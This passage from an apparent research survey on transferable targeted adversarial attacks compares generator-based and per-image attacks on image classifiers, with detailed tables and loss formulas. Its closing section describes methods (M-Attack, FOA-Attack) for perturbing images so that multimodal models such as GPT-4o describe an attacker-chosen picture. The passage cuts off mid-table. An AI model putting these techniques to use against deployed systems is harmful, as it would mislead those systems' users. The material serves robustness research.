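On unseen classes, C-GSP does no better than a random choice among 1,000 labels, which would succeed 0.1% of the time. GAKer does much better, but it succeeds only about a quarter to a third as often as it does on seen classes. On seen classes, specifying the target class with an example image has no consistent advantage over using a label, since ESMA is slightly ahead of GAKer with two of the three surrogates.

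The 800 classes are "unseen" only in the sense that the generator never trained on them. The surrogate did, because it is an ordinary ImageNet classifier. GAKer runs that surrogate on the target photograph during the attack, so the generator receives features from a network that has already learned to recognise the target class. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) argues that this largely explains GAKer's success on unseen classes.

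### CD-MTA and unfamiliar datasets

Gonçalves and colleagues make a related objection to earlier attacks presented as working across datasets. Even when CD-AP or CGNC trains its generator on comics, it uses a surrogate model trained on the victim's dataset, which the owner of a real victim model might keep private.

Their attack, CD-MTA, also takes a target photograph, but it doesn't use the surrogate after training. The generator processes both photographs with its own single encoder. It then normalises the panda's feature maps and rescales and shifts them with values computed from the dog's. The single-target attack DGTA-PI does something similar with one stored summary of the target class. CD-MTA's values vary by position, so they preserve where each part of the dog appears in its photograph.

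The loss compares feature maps from the middle of the surrogate instead of its final output:

10 · [1 − cos(F_mid(x′), F_mid(x_t))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))]

F_mid gives the surrogate's feature maps at 14 × 14 resolution, and E is the generator's encoder. Earlier researchers generally avoided comparing an altered image with one target photograph, because a dog might be on the left in one picture and on the right in another. CD-MTA's generator receives the same target photograph that the loss uses, so it can put the dog's features in matching positions.

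The attack depends mostly on the first part of the loss and failed almost completely without it. Adding the second part clearly helped mainly against transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate on the transformer DeiT from 7.9% to 15.1%, but on ResNet-152 only from 56.3% to 56.9%. The choice of layer mattered more. Gonçalves and colleagues got worse results from earlier layers, which probably distinguish objects too poorly, and from later ones, which they think are too closely tied to the training classes.

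On the same 800 unseen ImageNet classes, CD-MTA succeeded about twice as often as GAKer. Its success rate over eight victim models averaged 27.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 28.5% with DenseNet-121, while GAKer averaged 13.8% with either. The comparison overstates two of GAKer's scores for VGG-19. CGNC averaged about 1%, although the CLIP text vectors it uses should contain some information about classes missing from the generator's training.

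CD-MTA isn't completely independent of the unseen classes either, because the middle layers of its surrogate were trained on all 1,000 classes. For a stricter test, Gonçalves and colleagues trained the attacks on ImageNet and used victim models trained on seven other datasets, whose classes the attacks had never covered. The table gives the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. For birds, aircraft and cars, the victim is also a ResNet-50, trained on the corresponding dataset.

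| Victim's training data | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 0.54% | 1.14% | 9.07% |
| Aircraft | 1.74% | 1.18% | 13.37% |
| Cars | 0.56% | 0.48% | 8.87% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.00% | 0.82% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 9.86% | 3.60% | 11.76% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 10.24% | 3.90% | 6.69% |
| SVHN (10 digits) | 9.87% | 2.00% | 19.26% |

Gonçalves and colleagues call CD-MTA's results modest, and on some datasets they are weaker than they look. A random choice among ten classes succeeds 10% of the time, so CD-MTA's 11.76% on CIFAR-10 is barely better than chance, and its 6.69% on STL-10 is worse. CGNC scores higher on STL-10, but only at about the chance rate, so its score isn't evidence of success either. The bird results are more convincing, because CD-MTA succeeds 18 times as often as the 0.5% expected by chance. GAKer's drop to 1.14% on birds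 also supports the argument that its results on unseen ImageNet classes depended on a surrogate trained on those classes.

Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier attacks to overfitting to the training classes. To test this, they made 40,000 adversarial examples with each attack, all aimed at the 800 unseen classes, and examined the ones that the victim models misclassified. With CGNC and GAKer, the models assigned about 30% of these to one of the 200 training classes. The share was close to 20% with CD-MTA and about 20% with random noise, and the training classes make up 20% of all 1,000 classes.

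This is good evidence that CGNC and GAKer are biased towards familiar classes, but the excess is only about ten percentage points. About 70% of CGNC's misclassified examples received the label of an unseen class, but rarely the requested one. Most of CGNC's failures therefore need another explanation. CGNC may not have learned to turn the phrase for a new class into a pattern that works.

Adversarial training weakens CD-MTA by an amount that depends on the perturbations used in training. Against a ResNet-50 trained on perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value, CD-MTA's success rate on unseen ImageNet classes was between 0.15% and 0.56%, depending on the surrogate. The rate was between 3.1% and 13.7% against a ResNet-50 trained on perturbations with a limit on their Euclidean length.

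## How much success does an attack lose by serving many targets?

Chen and colleagues call multi-target attacks inherently more challenging than single-target ones. This could mean that attacks on any one class succeed less often, that the generator takes more training, or that success varies more from class to class. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a generator for eight classes may take longer to train than a generator for one, but take far less time than eight separate generators and succeed almost as often as they do.

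### Why one generator should do worse than several

Suppose an attacker can train either a separate generator for each class or one generator of the same size for all of them. Let R_c(θ) be the average loss on the surrogate when a generator with weights θ perturbs the training photographs towards class c. The lowest losses that the attacker can reach are in this order:

mean over c of [ min over θ of R_c(θ) ] ≤ min over θ of [ mean over c of R_c(θ) ]

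On the left, the attacker picks the best weights for each class separately, while on the right it uses one set for all classes. The right side can't be lower, because an attacker with separate generators could always give each of them the best shared weights. The two sides are equal only if a single set of weights is best for every class.

Suppose a generator has one adjustable weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)² for "dog" and (w − 3)² for "viaduct". Two separate generators can both reach a loss of zero, one with w = 1 and the other with w = 3. A shared generator does best at w = 2, where each class has a loss of 1. If the shared generator had a second weight that was added to w only for "viaduct", setting w to 1 and the second weight to 2 would bring both losses back to zero. Similarly, a generator large enough to contain a separate network for each class, and to select one based on the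 class input, could perform as well as separate generators. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute their weaker results with many classes to the limited capacity of a single generator.

Like the earlier inequality for sharing across images, this one holds only on the surrogate and with the best possible weights. On a victim model, a generator that handles several classes might do better than a single-class one, if sharing weights makes it fit the surrogate less closely.

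### The same generator before and after specialising

The closest comparison comes from CGNC and Dual-Flow. Each was tested as a multi-target attack, then fine-tuned separately for each of eight target classes. The table gives average success rates on six victim models, from results listed by Chen and colleagues for 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16.

| Surrogate | Attack | Multi-target | After single-target tuning | Gain in percentage points |
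|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | CGNC | 52.80% | 70.00% | 17.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow | 73.96% | 76.79% | 2.8 |
| ResNet-152 | CGNC | 58.40% | 68.84% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow | 70.76% | 73.20% | 2.4 |

Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.12% for the last single-target result, but that average includes the 93.65% rate on the surrogate. Without it, the six victim models average 73.20%.

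On the surrogates, where the inequality applies, specialising raised CGNC's success rate by only 1.3 to 2.8 points, so most of its gain came from better transfer. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the success rate rose by about 5 points on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, but by 11 to 18 points on Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. However, success rates near 100% can hide differences in loss, because an image that the surrogate barely classifies as the target class counts the same as one it classifies with near certainty. Limited capacity could still explain the weaker transfer of multi-target perturbations if it leaves them only just strong enough to fool the surrogate.

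The single-target versions also had more training. Fang and colleagues trained CGNC for ten passes over the photographs, drawing a random target for each one. If they drew only from the eight test classes, each class received the equivalent of 1.25 passes. Fine-tuning added five passes for a single class, so the specialised generator had about five times as much training on its class as the multi-target one. On the same assumption, Dual-Flow was trained on about 50,000 photographs per class in multi-target training and another 40,000 in fine-tuning, or 1.8 times as many. This difference in extra training may explain part of CGNC's larger gain.

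Fine-tuning also added random square erasing. CGNC did not reliably improve without it, so concentrating on one class alone was not enough. The differences in the table probably overstate how much success an attack loses by serving eight targets. A cleaner test would give the multi-target generator the same extra training, also with erased squares.

### One generator against eight

Yang and colleagues compared one C-GSP generator with eight CD-AP generators, one for each target class. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the C-GSP generator averaged 51.1% success on the six victim models, while the CD-AP generators averaged 45.1%. With ResNet-152, the averages were 47.0% and 40.7%. On the surrogates, the CD-AP generators did slightly better, with 94.2% against 93.4% on Inception-v3 and 96.6% against 93.2% on ResNet-152.

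This comparison shows that a multi-target generator can beat a set of single-target ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of targeting several classes. Yang and colleagues attribute C-GSP's lead to its use of tanh and to blurring during training.

The lead also depends on which paper's scores are right. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues report 66.9% for C-GSP on Inception-v4 and 66.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Fang and colleagues list 46.6% and 36.7% for the same tests. With Fang and colleagues' figures, C-GSP's average over the six victim models falls to 42.7%, below that of CD-AP, and CGNC beats C-GSP with both surrogates.

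Papers disagree similarly about TTP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 46.0% for eight TTP generators, whereas Chen and colleagues list 31.1%. The two papers use the same six victims except for one DenseNet, which differs in size, and the gap remains when it is excluded. The gap is nearly as large as the biggest gain from specialising in the table above. Wang and colleagues found that several published attacks failed to beat established baselines under uniform settings, and they suspect that some earlier comparisons were unfair. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence of how much success an attack loses by serving many targets.

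### What happens as the number of classes grows

C-GSP and CGNC both become less effective with many target classes. Fang and colleagues trained both kinds of generator for 8 to 200 classes, and CGNC declined more gradually with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With ResNet-152 and 200 classes, CGNC was 14.7 percentage points ahead of C-GSP. They estimate that five CGNC generators for 200 classes each could cover ImageNet about as well as 20 C-GSP generators for 50 classes each.

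Limited capacity is only one possible reason for the decline. If the attacker keeps total training fixed at ten passes, going from 8 to 200 classes cuts the training per class from 1.25 passes to 0.05. The added classes may also be harder targets, which would lower the average even if the attack remained as effective on the first eight. Measuring success on the same eight classes throughout, with equal training per class, would rule out both alternatives.

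The results for all 1,000 classes suggest that harder targets greatly reduce success. When Yang and colleagues used their 20 C-GSP generators with random targets, the success rate ranged from 22.9% on GoogLeNet to 37.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2, and the average was well below that of one generator with eight classes.

Both tests also included tailored attacks. A tailored attack has no generator capacity to divide among classes, so if its success rate also falls, the targets themselves must be harder. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the six victims, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. SI-DIM is a version of DIM that also uses dimmed copies of the picture.

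| Attack | Eight classes | Random targets from 1,000 | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 51.1% | 29.1% | 43% |
| DIM | 2.4% | 1.3% | 43% |
| Logit | 3.2% | 2.0% | 38% |
| SI-DIM | 3.5% | 2.5% | 30% |

The tailored attacks lost between 30% and 43% of their success. Much of C-GSP's decline is therefore probably due to harder targets rather than to the increase from 8 to 50 classes per generator. The comparison is rough, because a 2% rate means only about 20 successes on each victim, and proportional losses from such different success rates may not be comparable. But it suggests that the usual eight classes are easier than average.

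The face-recognition results follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues tested attacks that make 1,000 faces pass as one target person, and then as each of five people. With one target, C-GSP's success rate ranged from 52.2% to 83.5% on four victim networks and averaged 64.3%. With five targets, the average fell 6.4 points to 57.9%. Among the tailored attacks, MIM fell 5.0 points, from 27.1% to 22.1%, and DIM fell 5.7 points, from 32.9% to 27.2%. Since the tailored attacks lost similar amounts, most of C-GSP's loss is probably due to which people were the targets rather than how many there were. On one of the victims, FaceNet, C-GSP did slightly better with five targets.

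CGNC almost always fails on classes left out of training, even on the surrogate models, where Gonçalves and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 2.5% to 3.7% of attempts. Poor transfer to other models therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

### Do similar classes interfere with each other?

Yang and colleagues found that C-GSP did worse with a group of similar classes than with a varied group. By the simple capacity argument, we would expect the opposite, because similar classes should have nearly the same best weights and so be easy to combine.

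They attribute this to mutual influence among the classes, and the generator may produce perturbations that are too much alike when two class inputs are similar. But similar classes could also be harder for any attack to target, because a perturbation aimed at one breed of dog can easily make the classifier predict another breed. Separate generators for the same two groups of classes would show how much of the difference comes from training the classes together.

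### Easy and hard target classes

In some of the earliest targeted attacks, some target classes were much harder to reach than others. In tests on digits, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) found that an attacker could easily turn other digits into a 0, 8 or 9, but had great difficulty producing a 1 or 7. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that an attack turned 97% of 1s into 8s but only 0.1% into 0s. Direction also mattered, since 94.4% of 9s became 7s but only 20.8% of 7s became 9s. The easiest targets in the 2018 paper were 2, 3 and 8, so only 8 was among the easy targets in both papers. A target's difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the network and the attack.

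More recent attacks show differences just as large. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a universal targeted attack that uses CLIP. The table gives its success rates for five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, over five victim models.

| Target class | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 85.0% | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Tiger | 80.5% | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| Motorcycle | 80.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
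| Cup | 63.7% | 79.9% | 71.3% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 20.7% |

The five classes average 71%, or 84% without "road". "Road" was the hardest target on every victim, so the difficulty isn't specific to one network. The same attack also had a relatively low success rate for "Labrador" on ImageNet. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* explains that classifiers recognise such classes by features, such as colours or coarse patterns, that an adversarial example can't easily reproduce. This seems plausible for "road", since a small perturbation can hardly turn a whole picture grey. For "Labrador", competition from ImageNet's many other dog breeds may be just as important.

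For a fixed target, success also depends on the original picture. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) tested attacks whose surrogate model had no class for the target, so the attacker aimed at a related class instead. When the attacker used "lizard" as a substitute for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. Monkeys were not the easiest starting point for every target, so an attacker would have to find good combinations of picture and target case by case.

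Testing too few classes can therefore give a misleading result. For each ImageNet photograph, AutoAttack, a widely used set of robustness tests, tries the nine target classes to which the classifier gives the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two photographs on which AutoAttack failed but an attack targeting another class succeeded. The successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by the classifier's score.

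These differences occur even when each class has its own generator. TTP trains one per class, yet it was far more successful with "hippopotamus" than with "grey owl". Multi-target training might widen the differences if easy classes take up most of a generator's capacity, or narrow them if hard classes benefit from what the generator learns for easy ones. An average over classes can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would need to compare each class's success rate before and after specialising, with equal training.

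### How far have better generators closed the gap?

With eight target classes, the best multi-target generator loses little success. Before any fine-tuning, Dual-Flow has a higher average success rate than every earlier single-target attack that Chen and colleagues list, including the fine-tuned CGNC. Fine-tuning Dual-Flow for a single target adds less than three points. CGNC's multi-target version matches DGTA-PI's separate generators when the surrogate is Inception-v3, at 52.8% each, but with ResNet-152 it reaches 58.4%, compared with their 65.4%.

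To help identify which improvements mattered, Fang and colleagues removed parts of CGNC and tested each version with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. A version with class labels and no cross-attention averaged 57.4% success over four victims. Replacing the labels with text raised this to 59.2%, and adding cross-attention raised it to 65.4%. C-GSP, which also uses labels, averages 47.4% on the same four victims in Yang and colleagues' results. Differences other than text and cross-attention, such as CGNC's training on altered copies of each photograph, must therefore account for about 10 of the 18 points between C-GSP and the full CGNC.

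Better generators may thus have improved attacks enough overall to offset the success lost by serving many targets, without removing that loss. Dual-Flow gains little from specialising, which is evidence that the loss has also shrunk, but this evidence covers only eight classes.

Chen and colleagues repeated their multi-target test on 50,000 photographs, and the averages for CGNC and Dual-Flow changed by no more than 1.3 points. The standard test therefore uses enough photographs, but its choice of classes is a serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues introduced the eight classes, and Yang, Fang and Chen, each with colleagues, reused them. If ImageNet classes varied as much as the five CIFAR-100 classes above, an average over eight random ones would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Comparing two attacks on the same eight classes is safer because both are tested on the same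 easy and hard targets, but an attack may still do better on these eight than on the other 992.

The eight classes, which include "sea lion" and "barometer", are also quite different from one another, so the test shows little about interference between similar classes. It also doesn't show whether Dual-Flow would still lose only two or three points with 200 or 1,000 classes. Attackers have the strongest reason to use a shared generator at that scale, because they would otherwise have to train a separate one for each class.

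## Which transfers better to an unseen model, a tailored or a shared attack?

No shared attack can beat a complete tailored search on the surrogate, so sharing can only help on victims that differ from the surrogate. Papers on generators usually claim that it does. Chen and colleagues write that tailored attacks often transfer poorly, while shared attacks transfer better because they generalise over a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that a tailored attack overfits to one image and one surrogate, whereas a generator has to work on many images and so depends less on the details of any one of them.

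### Results that favour shared attacks

The table gives success rates that Chen and colleagues list for 1,000 photographs, eight target classes and a budget of 16. The victim figures are averages over the six models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Inception-v3 as surrogate: on the surrogate | On victims | ResNet-152 as surrogate: on the surrogate | On victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM (tailored) | 99.90% | 0.48% | 99.70% | 0.38% |
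| Logit (tailored) | 99.60% | 3.18% | 95.70% | 9.87% |
| SU (tailored) | 99.59% | 4.26% | 95.08% | 12.80% |
| C-GSP (shared) | 93.40% | 51.08% | 93.20% | 47.03% |
| Dual-Flow (shared) | 90.08% | 73.96% | 92.39% | 70.76% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, these five attacks rank in exactly the opposite order on the victims as on the surrogate, as overfitting would predict. The pattern doesn't always hold, since CGNC beats C-GSP on both the surrogate and the victims.

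Chen and colleagues report the same figures for MIM and C-GSP that Yang and colleagues had already published, so the table isn't a second, independent test of those attacks. Yang and colleagues ran MIM for only 10 rounds, which puts it at a disadvantage. But they ran the Logit attack for 300 rounds, and it still reached only 3.18% with Inception-v3 as the source model.

### Perturbations without photographs

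Yang and colleagues support their explanation by giving classifiers the perturbations without the photographs. They trained C-GSP on Inception-v3, and its perturbations produced an average confidence in the target class that ranged from 0.35 on ResNet-152 to 0.46 on DenseNet-201, compared with less than 0.01 for MIM. The researchers suggest that C-GSP's pattern transfers because classifiers trained on the same data recognise a class by similar features.

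Before the test, Yang and colleagues rescaled the perturbations from [−16, 16] to [0, 255], which multiplies the contrast by about eight. The test therefore shows that the pattern contains target features, but not how much they contribute at the strength used in an attack. MIM is also a weak representative of tailored attacks. Like Zeng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues computed patterns on a plain grey image and added them to photographs. They did this for every ImageNet class and measured success on the network they had used to make the pattern.

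| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The Logit attack does well on VGG-16 but rarely succeeds on Inception-v3, the surrogate in Yang and colleagues' test. The contrast between C-GSP and MIM may partly reflect the choice of surrogate and loss, as well as whether the attack is shared or tailored.

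### The same tailored attack from four surrogates

The surrogate also greatly affects transfer. Zhao and colleagues ran the Logit attack on four surrogate networks and tested each set of perturbations on three others. After 300 rounds, the average targeted success rate was 48.2% from ResNet-50, 30.0% from DenseNet-121, 8.4% from VGG-16 and 4.0% from Inception-v3.

The last figure is close to the 3.18% in Chen and colleagues' table, so a badly run baseline probably doesn't explain their Inception-v3 result. Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate for this attack, but C-GSP and Dual-Flow do well with the same surrogate, which is evidence in favour of generators.

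Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-152 also has skip connections, yet Chen and colleagues list an average of only 9.87% for the Logit attack from that network. Yang and colleagues, whose figures overlap with those of Chen and colleagues, used a revised version of ResNet, and different versions may behave differently as surrogates.

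At least the results from ResNet-50 seem reliable, since two papers report similar rates. Using cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 42.6% on DenseNet-121, 30.4% on VGG-16 and 4.1% on Inception-v3. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports 44.9%, 30.5% and 3.9% for the same pairs. In the same paper, fine-tuning a finished perturbation and averaging the results along the way raised the three rates to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%, with the attack still tailored to each image.

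### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested many more tailored attacks. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ran targeted attacks for 300 rounds. Their test set has 1,000 images, each with an assigned target class. They also tested three generators: TTP, M3D and AIM, which adds information from an additional picture of the target. The last column of the table gives the average across the seven undefended victims, of which three are convolutional networks and four are transformers or close relatives.

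| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Average of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (tailored) | 80.5% | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| M3D (generator) | 89.2% | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere (tailored) | 64.2% | 44.5% | 54.0% |
| CFM (tailored) | 54.2% | 46.9% | 47.6% |
| TTP (generator) | 71.8% | 32.8% | 36.6% |
| AIM (generator) | 51.6% | 15.7% | 28.7% |
| Logit (tailored) | 22.8% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| SU (tailored) | 6.2% | 2.8% | 5.4% |

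The best and worst attacks in the table are both tailored, and the generators fall in between. L2T, which was developed for untargeted attacks, beats M3D on six of the seven victims. The gap is widest on PiT, a transformer, where L2T succeeds on 75.3% of images and M3D on 35.8%.

Wang and colleagues themselves warn against ranking different categories of attack this way. The categories aren't mutually exclusive, because an attacker can combine the loss from one attack with the image changes from another. The benchmark generally adds each new transformation or loss to momentum alone and doesn't test combinations across categories. This probably puts several tailored attacks at a disadvantage, because momentum alone helps little with targeted transfer.

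Wei and colleagues, for example, built SU on a base that also includes random resizing and gradient smoothing. In their tests from ResNet-50, using the Logit loss, attacks combined with SU beat ODI by an average of 6 percentage points. ODI pastes the altered picture onto a random three-dimensional object in each round. In the benchmark, however, ODI averages 21.9% on the seven victims and SU only 5.4%. Results for the Logit attack differ similarly. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it reaches 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 22.8% in the benchmark.

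The generators may also have been at a disadvantage. TTP and M3D both score slightly higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although a generator normally does best on its surrogate. This is possibly because the ResNet-50 in the test has different weights from the one used to train the generators. Wang and colleagues recommend recent ResNet weights from the torchvision library, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. If the generators were trained against older weights, the two kinds of attack did not use the same surrogate.

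Target classes also complicate the comparison. *S4ST* calls it computationally prohibitive to train a single-target generator, such as TTP or M3D, for every label in this test set. If the generators were tested on fewer classes than the tailored attacks, their mix of easy and hard targets was also different.

### Why the two sets of figures cannot be merged

The tests behind L2T's 77.6% and Dual-Flow's 73.96% differ in almost everything that affects transfer, so the similar scores don't show that the two attacks transfer about equally well. Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as surrogates, and their undefended victims were all convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and included transformers among the victims. Chen and colleagues also tested each photograph with all eight of their chosen target classes, which are probably easier than average,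 while Wang and colleagues assigned each photograph a single target class.

The papers also use different baselines, and each omits some of the best attacks of the other kind. Chen and colleagues leave L2T, Everywhere and CFM out of their comparison, and Wang and colleagues leave C-GSP, CGNC and Dual-Flow out of their targeted tests. A difference between L2T's rate in one paper and Dual-Flow's in the other would reflect the surrogate, victims and targets as well as the attack.

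Wang and colleagues identify other common ways that comparisons become unfair. Some papers introduce a new image transformation but compare it only with attacks that change how the gradient is used, which are usually weaker. Others test adversarial examples before saving them as ordinary image files, although saving rounds the pixel values and may weaken the perturbation. Many recent attacks compute gradients for several copies of the image in each round, so a higher success rate may only reflect the extra computation.

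Stopping attacks too early can even reverse their ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy with Po+Trip, an older loss designed for targeted attacks, using several surrogates at once. Po+Trip led 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 rounds, but cross-entropy led 87.7% to 84.4% after 100. They argue that comparing attacks before they converge means little, especially when a real attacker could easily run more rounds.

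### Comparisons with the same surrogate and targets

Zhao and colleagues also compared the Logit attack with TTP. Both attacks used the same ten target classes and the same surrogates, either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets together.

| Surrogate | Budget | DenseNet-121: TTP | DenseNet-121: Logit | VGG-16: TTP | VGG-16: Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
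| Four ResNets | 16 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets | 8 | 63.2% | 92.6% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP leads only in the first row, by four to six percentage points. This is far smaller than the sixteenfold lead over tailored attacks that Naseer and colleagues reported.

Extra surrogates help the Logit attack more than TTP. Zhao and colleagues suggest TTP can already learn good target features from one surrogate because it trains on so many pictures. They also suggest TTP depends on large, recognisable patterns of the target class, which are harder to fit into a budget of 8. The results are consistent with both suggestions but don't test either separately.

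*S4ST* makes a broader comparison, using a tailored attack that relies mainly on changing the picture's scale. The search runs for 900 rounds. In nine out of ten, on average, the attacker either enlarges a random crop or shrinks the picture, by a factor of up to 1.7. The attacker also flips the picture, changes its colours, and divides it into six blocks that are rescaled separately.

A tailored attack made on ResNet-50 with momentum and gradient smoothing, but none of these changes, had an average success rate of 0.8% on 14 victims. Adding scaling alone raised the average to 58.2%, and the full set of changes raised it to 83.0%. The full attack reached 85.9% on Inception-v3, which had seemed very hard to attack in Zhao and colleagues' tests. *S4ST* attributes these results to the training of most vision models on randomly cropped and rescaled pictures. Networks that differ in other ways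 therefore share a tolerance to changes of scale, and a perturbation that works at many scales on one network is more likely to work on another.

*S4ST* compares its own attack with shared attacks, using the same ten target classes for every method and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The S4ST attack averages 77.7%, and CFM, combined with random resizing and momentum, averages 71.5%. Among the methods that need a large training set, which include the generators TTP, M3D and C-GSP and a universal perturbation, the best averages 71.6%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, M3D leads CFM by 14 points. The techniques combined with CFM in *S4ST* probably account for much of the difference.

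This is the best available evidence that tailored attacks can match or beat generators under shared conditions, but the comparison appears in a paper that introduces one of the competing attacks. It also covers only one surrogate and leaves out Dual-Flow, the strongest generator in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Why random changes to the picture can replace a training set

Tailored attacks that change the picture in every round have an objective similar to a generator's:

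tailored, with random changes T: mean over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), c)
generator: mean over images x of L(f(x + Gθ(x)), c)

A generator is trained on many different photographs, while L2T and S4ST use many versions of the same photograph. In both cases, the attacker lowers an average loss over many inputs, which favours patterns that work more generally.

The overfitting explanation is therefore partly right. A search that uses only one unchanged image fits that image and the surrogate too closely. But an attack can also be tailored to an image by searching over several altered versions of it.

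### The effect of training data

Comparisons between tailored and shared attacks usually give them different amounts of data. A tailored attack needs one image and a surrogate model. M3D trains each generator on about 50,000 images, and C-GSP, CGNC and Dual-Flow use the ImageNet training set, which most of the victim models were also trained on. *S4ST* objects that this breaks the black-box setting, in which the attacker shouldn't have the victim's training data. So part of the generators' success might come from the data, whether or not sharing an attack across images also helps.

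Evidence from untargeted attacks suggests that the exact choice of training photographs matters little. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) trained generators to change the surrogate's mid-layer features as much as possible. With a perturbation budget of 10, generators trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs fooled victims other than the surrogate on 86.8% of images, averaged over five surrogates. The average was 88.6% for generators trained on 40,000 comics and 85.0% for those trained on 80,000 paintings. Success levelled off at around 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Chest X-rays worked much worse, so the training pictures need to somewhat resemble the ones under attack.

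Targeted attacks may depend more on data, since TTP needs photographs of the target class and Dual-Flow starts from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images. In all these cases, the surrogate was also trained on ImageNet. That helps both tailored and shared attacks, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

SASD-WS helps separate the effect of extra data from the effect of sharing a perturbation or generator, because it further trains the surrogate on 1.2 million ImageNet images and then runs a tailored attack on it. It reached 71.6% in *S4ST*'s comparison, the highest rate among the methods that used a large training set. The best use of extra data in that test was therefore to improve the surrogate for a tailored attack rather than to train a generator. The S4ST attack achieved an even higher rate and used no extra data.

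### What remains of the usual claim

The overfitting claim holds for tailored attacks that run for few iterations and don't transform the input image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, even 300 iterations of the Logit attack with random resizing transfer far worse than the generators C-GSP and Dual-Flow. *S4ST* tested its attack with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and a vision transformer as single surrogates, but not with Inception-v3, where the older tailored attacks were weakest. The generators' lead on Inception-v3 may well shrink against newer tailored attacks, but these results can't show by how much.

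Shared attacks don't always transfer better than tailored ones. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the best tailored attacks transfer at least as well as the generators tested alongside them. Shared attacks can also transfer poorly. In Yang and colleagues' "sea lion" tests from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, the universal perturbation succeeded on only 1.6% of images, compared with 29.8% for C-GSP.

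## How do the distinctions apply to multimodal and language models?

The victim models in the earlier sections output a class from a fixed list. A multimodal large language model, such as GPT-4o, instead takes an image and a question and generates a text answer. An image encoder converts the image into features (lists of numbers), which a language model uses along with the question to produce the answer.

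The attacker's target can therefore be a sentence for the model to write, or a second picture for it to describe instead of the one it receives, rather than a class. Given a perturbed photograph of a panda, for example, the model might describe a dog on a beach. The number of possible targets is unlimited, so an attacker can't prepare a perturbation for each one beforehand. The attacker must either run a new search for each target or train a network that takes the target as an input, as GAKer does for classifiers.

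### Pulling one picture towards another

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, a tailored attack that uses three versions of CLIP's image encoder as surrogates. In each round, the attacker takes a random crop of the perturbed photograph and another of the target picture, enlarges both, and adjusts δ to increase

mean over encoders f of cos( f(crop of x + δ), f(crop of x_target) )

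The search relies on the victim's encoder responding to the perturbed picture much as CLIP does, and it doesn't involve a language model. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead of crops, the surrogates' features came closest to the target's, but the attack succeeded least often on the victims. This is the same overfitting that weakens tailored attacks on classifiers.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which also uses the features of small patches. The attacker groups each picture's patch features into a few clusters, then pairs the two sets of clusters to minimize the total mismatch. The loss combines this mismatch with the mismatch between the whole pictures.

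### Judging success by comparing texts

Li and colleagues decide whether an attack has worked by having the victim model describe both the perturbed picture and the target picture. A second language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They count a score above 0.3 as a success, but their instructions to the second model define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. The instructions require the two descriptions to have the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher.

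The threshold has a large effect. The table gives success rates on GPT-4o for 1,000 photographs. AnyAttack is an earlier attack that uses a trained generator.

| Similarity required | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|
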